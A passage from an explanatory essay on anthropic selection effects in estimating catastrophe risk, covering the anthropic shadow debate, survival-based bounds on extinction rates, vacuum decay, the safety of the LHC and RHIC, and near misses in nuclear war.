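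Yudkowsky's urge to bet on a twenty-first failure would make sense if he believed in a lasting fault or a protector. It is weaker evidence about whether he thinks the machine is deadly, since in that case nobody would be left to collect if he lost. A better test is to write down, before each attempt, the expected chance of failure and the step where it should occur, and then compare the predictions with the results. If the machine kept failing at the predicted step while every rehearsal worked, engineers would have good reason to think something was blocking it. They would still need other evidence that the blocked step was deadly, because a law like Nielsen and Ninomiya's could stop a collider whose collisions were harmless.

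## Do records of natural disasters understate the danger?

If a collider breaks down before its particles collide, no one learns what the collisions would have done. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions leave more evidence, because several have happened and life has survived them. Geologists estimate how often they happen by counting traces such as craters and layers of ash. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this method understates the rate of any disaster that could have prevented us from existing, because we can count only the ones that allowed us to exist.

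Ćirković had set out an earlier version of the argument in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). He argued that the asteroid that struck when the dinosaurs died out had to be about the right size, because a smaller or larger one would have kept humans from evolving. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had also warned, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), against inferring from life's long survival that such catastrophes must be rare. The 2010 paper won a best-paper award from the journal's editors, according to *Papers by Nick Bostrom*. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Anthropic shadow*, presents the bias as a fact.

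### An eruption with even odds

Ćirković and colleagues begin with one possible disaster in a given period of the past. P is the chance that it happens, and Q is the chance that humans survive if it does. Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced the human population to about a thousand some 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5) and humans have a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1).

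Out of 1,000 such histories, 500 have no eruption, and people survive in all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive in only 50. An eruption therefore appears in 50 of the 550 histories that have survivors, or 1 in 11. In general,

P(eruption | survivors) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of an eruption, 1/2, is 5.5 times the chance that survivors will find one in their past. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter and conclude that the actual probability of such an event is 5.5 times our initial estimate.

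The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Their clearest example is a collapse of the quantum vacuum, which would destroy the Earth and everything else in its path. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders would not trigger such a collapse, because cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions and the Earth and Moon have survived them for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival should not reassure us, because nobody could have observed that the Earth had been destroyed.

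### Which records might have a shadow

Ćirković and colleagues limit the argument to hazards that meet three conditions: the hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, we are uncertain enough about it, and we estimate its frequency mainly from traces on Earth. They consider supervolcanoes perhaps the best example. Some other hazards can also be studied through evidence that does not depend on what has happened to the Earth. Astronomers can look for exploding stars in other galaxies, and they can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star or black hole from what they know of the Sun's neighbourhood.

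Asteroids are an intermediate case. The Moon preserves craters far better than the Earth does, but scientists cannot date many of them precisely, and most of the big ones come from an unusually heavy bombardment about four billion years ago. Telescope searches now matter more than craters for estimating the danger.

The bias should be strongest for severe and recent events, because life may need tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. We could never find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid impact from the last 545 million years. A plot of known craters by size and age shows few that are both large and recent. Chicxulub, the crater from the end of the dinosaurs' time, is the only clear outlier.

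This plot is weak evidence of a shadow, because large impacts are rare in any period. If one the size of Chicxulub happens every 100 million years on average, there is a 90% chance that none happened in the last ten million, even without a selection effect. A reader redrew the plot in the forum discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* and found an impact in the corner that had looked empty. If anything, the new plot had more medium-sized craters from recent times, though the reader said this might only reflect better records of newer impacts.

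### Eleven periods and one eruption

Thomas accepts the calculation that leads to 1/11 but not the conclusion about our estimates. In his version, there is a chance P of an eruption before each generation on Earth is born, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P from the number of past eruptions. Thomas claims that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that P is close to the recorded frequency, just as he would be about a coin's chance of heads after many tosses.

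Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption. If Q is 0.1, the correction factor of 5.5 would raise the recorded frequency of 1/11 to 1/2.

He should start with the fact that life has survived. The chance of surviving one period is 1 − P(1 − Q), which is 55% at the higher rate and about 92% at the lower one. Over 11 periods, the chances fall to 0.14% and 39%. His existence therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.

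But the number of eruptions is then evidence for the higher rate. At that rate, survivors should expect an eruption in one period out of 11, so a record with exactly one is typical. At the lower rate, they should expect an eruption in one period out of 101, and most would find none. Given that life survived, exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more probable at the higher rate.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
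|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Survival and exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |
| Exactly one eruption, ignoring Q | 0.54% | 39% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

In the last row, eruptions are harmless, but the ratio is the same as in the row above. Life survives a single eruption with probability Q whether eruptions are common or rare, so including survival multiplies both probabilities by 0.1 and leaves their ratio unchanged, which is the sense in which the two effects cancel. If life survived only one eruption in a hundred, survival would favour the lower rate by about 650 to 1 and the record would favour the higher rate by about 9 to 1, so the combined ratio would still be 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

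A longer record does not strengthen the case for a correction. Given survival, a record of ten eruptions in 110 periods would favour the higher rate by more than 800,000 to 1, but survival itself would favour the lower rate by about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1.

Ćirković and colleagues suppose that recent eruptions would have been harder to survive than ancient ones. This also makes no difference, because the chance of survival then varies among the eruptions in the record but does not depend on P.

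Thomas compares the mistake to ignoring how common a disease is. Suppose 999 in 1,000 people with certain symptoms have a disease, and a test misses 1% of cases but never gives a healthy person a positive result. A negative result favours health by 100 to 1, but the odds of disease were 999 to 1 before the test, so they are still about 10 to 1 after it. Similarly, someone who corrects the eruption record by a factor of 5.5 uses the evidence from the frequency of eruptions but leaves out what was already known from survival.

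The figure of 5.5 describes the record Jack should expect if he already knows that P is 1/2. But he needs to infer P from the record he found.

The more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* also supports Thomas. In that model, α is the chance of a disaster, β is the chance that it is lethal, N is the number of disasters that could have occurred, and k is the number in the record. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters is

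[N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

Without its last factor, this is the ordinary formula for getting k heads in N tosses. In the paper's example, where N = 4 and k = 2, the expression is largest at α = 1/2, the recorded frequency, whatever the value of β. If all values of α and β are equally probable at the start, as the example assumes, the record also lowers the average estimate of β from 1/2 to 1/4, because life survived both disasters.

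When Q is zero, the record can't contain any eruptions. Thomas says that Jack should then be confident that P is close to zero. If fatal eruptions happened once in a hundred periods on average, life would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand periods. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, but so would an estimate of zero for a coin's chance of heads after a thousand tails in a row, even though survival doesn't affect which coin tosses we observe.

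### If the sky is still blue

Toby Crisford made the central point earlier, in a forum post called *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagined a planet where catastrophes never kill everyone, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years, the sky is still blue. Once the inhabitants have counted the past catastrophes, they learn nothing more from the colour of the sky about how often catastrophes happen. They would therefore be wrong to conclude that their record must understate the rate just because planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average.

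A commenter objected that the comparison ignores the fact that extinction leaves no observers. The commenter argued that if nobody could live under a green sky, the inhabitants should take the blue sky as given, leaving only the evidence from the frequency. The commenter later withdrew the argument.

Crisford replies to this kind of objection with a game of Russian roulette. One of two guns fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, fire it at yourself and survive. You have to play again, and you may keep your gun or switch to the other one. Planning to keep the same gun gives you about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while planning to switch gives you about a 0.1% chance, because switching guarantees one shot from the dangerous gun. So you have a reason to keep your gun, which you wouldn't have if surviving gave you no evidence about which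 gun it was.

In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Crisford wrote that its main claim was exactly what he had been trying to argue. He thought he may have spent too much of his own post on whether the existence of many inhabited planets could save the anthropic shadow argument.

### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

The blue sky example shows that arithmetic alone does not justify the 5.5-fold correction. A defender of the correction has to explain why extinction is different, and Thomas considers two possible reasons. He starts with a case like Crisford's. Jacob tosses a coin to measure its bias, and his dog, who sometimes barks when she sees heads, stays silent. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he can ignore the dog's silence.

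Eruptions, however, affect how many people ever live, while the dog's barking presumably doesn't. Thomas sets this difference aside by using his rule that beliefs should match known chances. That rule is disputed, and a supporter of SSA could object at this step.

The other difference is that Jack's own existence was at stake. To test whether this matters, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack. The Martians face no risk of extinction. Jill knows everything that Jack knows about the Earth's history, including that he exists and which generation he belongs to. Unlike Jack, she could have found that the Earth was dead.

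Suppose Jill estimates the rate of eruptions at 1/11 and Jack, after correcting for the shadow, estimates it at 1/2. Even after sharing all their facts, they would give very different odds on an eruption in the next period. The only remaining difference between them is that Jack can say "I am Jack" and Jill can say "I am Jill". This justifies Jack's higher estimate only if being Jack rather than Jill is more probable when eruptions are common. But whatever the eruption rate, their shared evidence leaves only two people either of them could be, and Thomas thinks the two possibilities are always equally likely.

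Thomas rejects the possible reply that Jack could be sure in advance that there had been no fatal eruption, while Jill had to find out. Jack infers that there was no fatal eruption from the fact that someone belongs to his generation on Earth, which Jill also knows. Before Jack knew anything about his own position, he could have been Jill.

This seems right for eruptions, and anyone who thinks that Jack's danger changes his evidence has to explain why. As Finnveden noted, a reference class that raised Jack's estimate would also raise Jill's if she used it. The comparison is harder to apply to a collapse of the vacuum, which would also destroy Mars, so no real Jill could live to study a dead Earth. In that case, Thomas has to rely more on his rule about chances.

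### What most survivors see

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued Thomas's working paper in September 2024. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal since, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom do not seem to have replied in print. The idea is still used, for example in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025), which applied it to world politics. One commenter there compared it to believing that a God-given power of the soul protects civilization from extinction. That would be unfair to the 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, who thought that our past luck gives us no protection and that we should worry more about the future.

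They were also right that survivors' records are biased on average. Imagine 10,000 planets where P is 1/2 and another 10,000 where it is 1/11, all with Q at 0.1. After 11 periods, about 14 planets of the first kind and 3,910 of the second still have life. Survivors on the more dangerous planets have recorded an average of one eruption per 11 periods, so if they use that frequency as their estimate, they will underestimate the rate by a factor of 5.5. Survivors on the safer planets have recorded an average of one eruption per 101 periods and will underestimate the rate by a factor of about nine.

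Survivors who find exactly one eruption in their 11 periods live on about 5 of the more dangerous planets and 386 of the safer ones. This record is typical on the dangerous planets and unusual on the safer ones, but far more of the safer planets have survivors. Nearly everyone with this record therefore lives on a safer planet, and for them 1/11 is exactly right. A survivor with this record should use 1/11 without correction, even though survivors' records are too low on average.

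The defence is stronger if there are a great many planets, all with the same unknown rate, and Jack's reference class contains only people who live after 11 periods. As in the Cold War example, with such a narrow class survival is no longer evidence about the rate, and the single eruption favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1. This is the full anthropic shadow, and Crisford agreed that these assumptions can produce it.

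If Jack instead includes all generations that ever live, and they are equally large, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 8 to 1. This ratio is lower than 72 to 1 because of the doomsday argument, but the reduction isn't enough to justify raising the estimate to 1/2.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) give a reason to use the larger class. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of selecting you from everyone in the reference class. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and does not know how many people live there or in the United States. Each Welsh person has the same tiny chance of being exactly like her, so she is more likely to exist if Wales has more people. The chance of selecting her is one divided by the population of both countries, so her birth in Wales is evidence about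 the Welsh share of that total.

Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, although they leave a formal theory to later work. A class of only people who live after 11 periods seems too small to answer how often life lasts that long. Their method also gives odds of about 8 to 1 in favor of the lower rate when applied to Jack with all generations in the class.

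Scott Alexander raised a different difficulty in the discussion of Thomas's paper. Most planets, perhaps 99.9%, cannot support life. Observers can only find themselves on habitable planets, so we would overestimate how common such planets are if we took the Earth as typical. He asked why selection would make us overestimate the things that keep us alive but not underestimate the things that would kill us.

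Records from a planet that still has life understate the danger to planets in general. Half of the 20,000 imaginary planets have the higher rate of eruptions, but 99.6% of those that still have life have the lower one. Survivors who assumed their own planet was typical would therefore badly underestimate the danger on the others. They would still be right to think their own planet was probably safe, just as we are right to expect the Earth to have water next year, however dry other planets are. An astronomer who used the Earth's craters to estimate how often asteroids sterilize planets around other stars would need to correct for the anthropic shadow, but a geologist estimating how often supervolcanoes erupt on Earth would not.

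## How low can the rate of extinction-level events be shown to be?

We can't estimate the rate of human extinction by counting past cases, as geologists do with eruptions and craters, because it has never happened. A long record of survival can still rule out high rates, because a species that faces a large risk of extinction every year seldom lasts long.

### The age of the species

If a species faces the same risk every year, at a rate μ, the probability that its total lifespan T reaches at least t years is

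P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this formula to all natural causes of human extinction together, including unknown ones. They used fossils from Ethiopia which show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is about one in a million if the annual risk is 1 in 14,000, and 99.8% if it is 1 in 100 million. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one, and is even stronger evidence against rates above 1 in 14,000. Requiring a likelihood ratio of only 10 gives a bound of 1 in 87,000. Over a century, the two bounds amount to risks of about 0.7% and 0.1%.

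Older starting points give tighter bounds.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Highest annual risk, at 10 to 1 | Highest annual risk, at a million to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

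Several human species died out during the two million years in the last row, so that row limits only the rate of events that would have ended the whole genus. Events that killed one species but spared its relatives could have been more common.

Someone who initially thought the 1-in-14,000 rate was a million times more likely than the very low one would end up thinking the two equally likely. But such a prior is hard to justify, since other mammals seem to have had lower extinction rates than 1 in 14,000 a year. The highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 a year.

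The formula does not require a constant risk. If the risk varied, the same calculation limits its average over the period. The upper bound still holds if farming and medicine have made us safer than our ancestors were, and it fails only for dangers that have grown.

### How long observers take to arise

A selection effect similar to the anthropic shadow applies here. A species may need a long time before it can date its own fossils, in which case any species that can do so will find that it has a long past, however dangerous that past was. To account for this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used four models of how observers arise to calculate how much evidence about the extinction rate the 200,000 years of survival add, given that humans became observers before dying out.

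In the simplest model, early humans become observers through a single chance event that is equally likely in any year. If the event takes 20,000 years on average, the relative likelihood of the 1-in-14,000 rate rises from 1 in a million to 2.3 in a million. If it takes billions of years on average, the bounds loosen only to about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 50,000.

The correction stays small because a high extinction risk also shortens the fossil records of the lineages that survive to produce observers. If extinction usually came within about a thousand years and observers took a million years on average to appear, very few lineages would produce observers. Those few would typically do so after about a thousand years, since hardly any would last longer, so their fossil record would be much shorter than ours.

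Two of the models make early observers less likely. One lets the chance of the event rise with time, and the other requires several events in succession. With two events, the typical record in the same example grows to only 2,000 years. To make a 200,000-year record typical at the 1-in-14,000 rate, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues needed about sixteen events, or a chance that rises extremely steeply. Observers would then have less than one chance in a trillion of appearing within the first 10,000 years.

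The last model assumes that observers always appear after a fixed time. If that time is 195,000 years, only the remaining 5,000 years count as evidence, and the million-to-one bound on annual risk loosens from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 360. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years is e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also accept that observers might have appeared unusually early. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

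They also compared the bound with records that selection should affect less. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the median human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000. Counting smaller mass extinctions as well as the big five, there have been 18 in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which would exceed the 1-in-87,000 bound if each one caused human extinction. But Toba was much larger than that, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after it. Most other great apes also show no population collapse at the time, although they might have shown one if humanity had survived only by great luck.

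Thomas objects to the correction itself, because it takes as given something that is evidence. We know that humans survived until now and that they became observers by now. If S is the time at which observers arise, the probability of both facts is

P(T ≥ t ≥ S) = P(S ≤ t) × e^(−μt)

In these models, the time observers need does not depend on the extinction rate. P(S ≤ t) is therefore the same for every μ and cancels when rates are compared. In the fixed-time model, humanity first had to survive 195,000 years, with probability e^(−195,000μ), and then another 5,000, with probability e^(−5,000μ). The product is e^(−200,000μ), as before. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues kept only the second factor.

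Thomas calculates that the bound returns to 1 in 14,000 in all four models. This changes little in the single-event model but a great deal in the fixed-time model, which its authors had already rejected. Both sides therefore end up with nearly the same number. Thomas's calculation is more secure, though, because it doesn't depend on how quickly language or science could have developed.

### A universe that has not decayed

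Vacuum decay is a harder case. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a bubble of a lower-energy state could form and expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, because the light from its edge would arrive with the bubble.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's formation date as evidence that such catastrophes are rare. They do not use life's long survival, because any observers would find themselves in a place that had escaped. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, when other habitable planets had already been forming for billions of years. If such catastrophes were common, few regions would have lasted long enough to form planets so late, and most observers would live on older planets than ours.

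Suppose, for example, that half of all habitable planets form 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the other half form after 9 billion. If τ is the average time before decay destroys a region, the chance that a region is still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ is 1 billion years, the extra 4 billion years make a late planet e⁴, or about 55, times less likely to produce observers, so only about 2% of observers live on late planets. If τ is 10 billion years, about 40% do. The time observers take to evolve after their planet forms reduces both chances by the same factor, so these percentages don't depend on it.

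Tegmark and Bostrom did this calculation with a detailed model of planet formation. They found that if τ were below 2.5 billion years, the chance of a formation date as late as the Earth's would be under 5%. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on τ is 1.1 billion years.

*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a reply to Tegmark and Bostrom's original paper, objected that their argument fails for most of the disasters they discuss. Hostile robots, for example, would presumably attack existing planets rather than wait for new ones to form. Early and late planets would then face the same danger while observers evolved on them, so the Earth's formation date would be no evidence about the rate. The objection is correct for such disasters, but vacuum decay also prevents later planets from forming. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's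 paper relies on the formation date only for disasters like vacuum decay, and uses the ages of planets and stars for the rest.

Thomas thinks the detour is unnecessary. The vacuum here has not decayed in the universe's history of about 13.7 billion years. The probability of this is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, which falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5 billion years. The same formula gives the other figures in the last column.

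| Confidence | Shortest average time before decay, from the Earth's formation date | The same, from the age of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 2.9 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 1.9 billion years |

The disagreement over principle changes the answer by less than a factor of two. Even at a rate of one event per 1.1 billion years, the chance of natural vacuum decay reaching us in the next century is below one in ten million.

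Tegmark and Bostrom also concluded that if natural collisions cause a disaster at most once in a billion years, colliders should cause one with a probability of at most 10⁻¹² a year. They relied on a comparison by the physicists who reviewed the safety of a collider at Brookhaven in New York, who said that nature produces comparable collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do.

### Worlds we could have done without

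For disasters that spread more slowly than light, we can use evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a lump of exotic matter in 4.6 billion years. A collapsed planet would still pull on the others, so we could have detected it. But Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the collapse might also have thrown out particles that destroyed the Earth, in which case we would not be here to observe it. The survival of distant planets and stars more than 10 billion years old helps to address this problem.

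The safety case for colliders uses the same kind of evidence. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit planets and stars with more energy than any machine can produce. In CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

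If each programme has a probability p of causing a disaster, the probability that N programmes are all harmless is about e^(−pN). This is 5% when p is 3/N, so a billion harmless programmes limit p to about 3 in a billion. Our existence depended on the Sun but not on any particular distant star, so one other star of the same size and age gives the same limit without a selection effect. A thousand such stars lower the limit to 3 in a trillion.

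This argument works only if the natural collisions match the artificial ones. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle may be almost at rest and stay in the Earth. When a cosmic ray strikes stationary matter, any new particle flies onward at great speed and might pass through a planet without doing anything, or break up on the way. The physicists therefore had to treat each feared disaster separately.

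**Vacuum decay.** The speed of the source does not matter here, because a bubble would expand regardless. In the Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) updated Hut and Rees's count of natural collisions close enough for their effects to have reached us. They found about 10⁴⁷ between iron nuclei, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. After allowing for cosmic rays containing much less gold than iron, they put the chance of a disaster during the machine's lifetime below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

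That bound counts our own survival as evidence. Someone who rejects that evidence can use Tegmark and Bostrom's 99.9% limit instead, which would allow about 12 decays in 13.7 billion years, where Jaffe and colleagues allowed about one. This roughly twelvefold loosening is small compared with the margin, so the selection effect hardly matters.

**Strangelets** are hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks. Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for a dangerous strangelet and considered each unlikely: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, a collision must be able to make them, and their stable form must have a negative charge, so that they attract ordinary nuclei.

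They also looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere and plenty of iron on its surface. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place there at the energies of an older Brookhaven machine, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. Given a plausible estimate of how many strangelets would survive slowing down in lunar soil, this puts the danger from RHIC at no more than 2 in 100 billion. But the limit depends heavily on which collisions count as comparable. If they must reach RHIC's higher energy, the limit rises to 1 in 100,000. If they must also involve gold nuclei, the Moon provides no limit.

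Collisions between cosmic rays in open space avoid the problem of speed, because some of them leave their products nearly at rest. Forming stars would sweep up any strangelets, which would then destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often these collisions can produce strangelets. This argument fails if strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay before a star can form, because they could then do damage on Earth without destroying stars.

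Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more loopholes in the two bounds, but noted that they do not affect the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues similarly noted of their own loopholes that an assumption that defeats a bound does not make dangerous strangelets more likely. Later measurements removed some of the doubt about the bounds. Ellis and colleagues report that when RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, the particles produced fitted the assumptions behind the argument from the Moon.

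Most physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once, but nobody has observed this. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) asked what would happen if one did not evaporate. Even a fast-moving charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth or the Sun. A neutral one could pass straight through both, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun would not show that a slow one made in a collider was safe.

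White dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, would stop neutral black holes as well. In the theories that allow colliders to make black holes, gravity is stronger than usual below a certain distance, and the larger this distance is, the faster black holes grow. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to become dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. Together these ranges cover every possible distance, so there is none at which a collider could threaten the Earth.

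Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They also assumed that the cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons would. They still had to rely on ordinary physics at larger scales, such as how matter falls towards a mass. The argument also has to be repeated for a more powerful machine. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) does this for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

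### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some of these probabilities are extraordinarily small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the LHC would cause a disaster. Like the official estimates quoted before the collider started, this figure assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows if it may not be. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

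P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. A more precise calculation would not help, because the total would still be one in a million even if the first term were zero.

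A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. One influential strangelet calculation had about 30 steps, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the calculation. Physicists have also made mistakes when lives depended on the answer. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

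Ord and colleagues also count the Brookhaven safety case as an example. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom objected that the case ignored selection effects. If Thomas is right, the safety case was not wrong to rely on our survival, and Tegmark and Bostrom were mistaken. Either way, capable people published a mistaken argument about whether the Earth was safe, so the example supports the general point equally well.

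For the LHC, they worked backwards from the number of deaths one might accept. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires the second term to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody had yet justified a figure that low, and that CERN's report should not settle the question.

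The obvious objection is that a flawed safety argument does not make disaster likely. A mistake in a proof leaves its conclusion only as doubtful as it was before anyone wrote the proof. P(X | not A) should reflect everything else we know, including that most new experiments cause no disaster. For strangelets, someone might give each of the four conditions a probability of 1 in 100, given that the earlier ones hold, which makes their combined probability 10⁻⁸. If the argument from the Moon had one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the second term would be 10⁻¹¹, far below the limit that Ord and colleagues set.

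They would probably answer that the four estimates also rest on theory, which could be wrong. That is fair, but it doesn't make 0.15% a natural starting point. The formula shows that nobody should read 10⁻⁴⁰ as the chance of disaster, but it doesn't show what the chance is. People who disagree about the chance mostly disagree about how dangerous an unfamiliar experiment is before anyone has analysed it.

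Independent arguments reduce the problem, because all of them must fail before the second term matters. The case about black holes has this form. If the theory of evaporation is wrong, the holes would probably also keep their electric charge, since evaporation and loss of charge depend on similar physics. Charged holes would have stopped in the Earth and Sun long ago. If that is wrong too, the argument from dense stars still applies.

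The age of our species calls for the same caution, because the chance that someone has misdated the fossils, or that the model is wrong in some other way, is much higher than one in a million. The million-to-one likelihood ratio therefore overstates the evidence, but the bound is fairly robust. If *Homo sapiens* were half as old as the fossils suggest, the bound would only double, from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 7,000.

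### Dangers with no natural record

All of these bounds assume that the danger existed throughout the record. Colliders are unusual among technologies because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Engineered microbes and nuclear arsenals have no comparable natural precedent, and Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude both from their bound.

Even vacuum decay would fall outside it if someone could create conditions that never occur in nature. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of 20 experts, who gave an average probability of 45% that our vacuum could decay, with answers from about 0% to 95%. More than half thought no technology could ever trigger decay, while a minority thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation might.

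Some dangers are partly natural. A disease that once killed a single isolated group can now travel by air, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The old record is still useful here because it shows how much modern conditions would have to raise the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural diseases to now have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern life must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on their tightest bound.

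If we apply the survival formula to the 81 years since nuclear weapons were first built in 1945, a likelihood ratio of 10 rules out only annual extinction risks above about 2.8%. A ratio of a million rules out only those above about 16%. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't show this from survival alone. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year. That is more than four times the highest natural risk consistent with 200,000 years of human survival.

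## What do survived near misses say about the chance of disaster?

The decades since 1945 are too few to rule out an annual risk of nuclear war of one or two per cent. People who want a better estimate often turn to near misses. Some find a long list of them alarming because each incident could have started a war, while others find it reassuring because none did.

Both have a point, because the annual risk has two parts. If λ is the average number of dangerous incidents a year, and q is the chance that one of them ends in nuclear war, then for small risks

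annual risk ≈ λ × q

Each new incident raises the estimate of λ, and each incident that people survive lowers the estimate of q.

### Thirteen incidents

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, lists thirteen cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used between October 1962 and October 2002. Over those 40 years, the average was 0.325 a year.

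To estimate q, suppose that at the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The chance of surviving k incidents is (1 − q)ᵏ, so each survived incident makes low values of q more probable. After k of them, the chance that the next one is fatal is

1/(k + 2)

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. The chance is 1/2 before any incident, 1/3 after one and 1/15 after thirteen. The annual risk is then 0.325 × 1/15, or about 2.2%.

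A longer list would hardly change this figure. If T is the length of the period in years, the annual risk is

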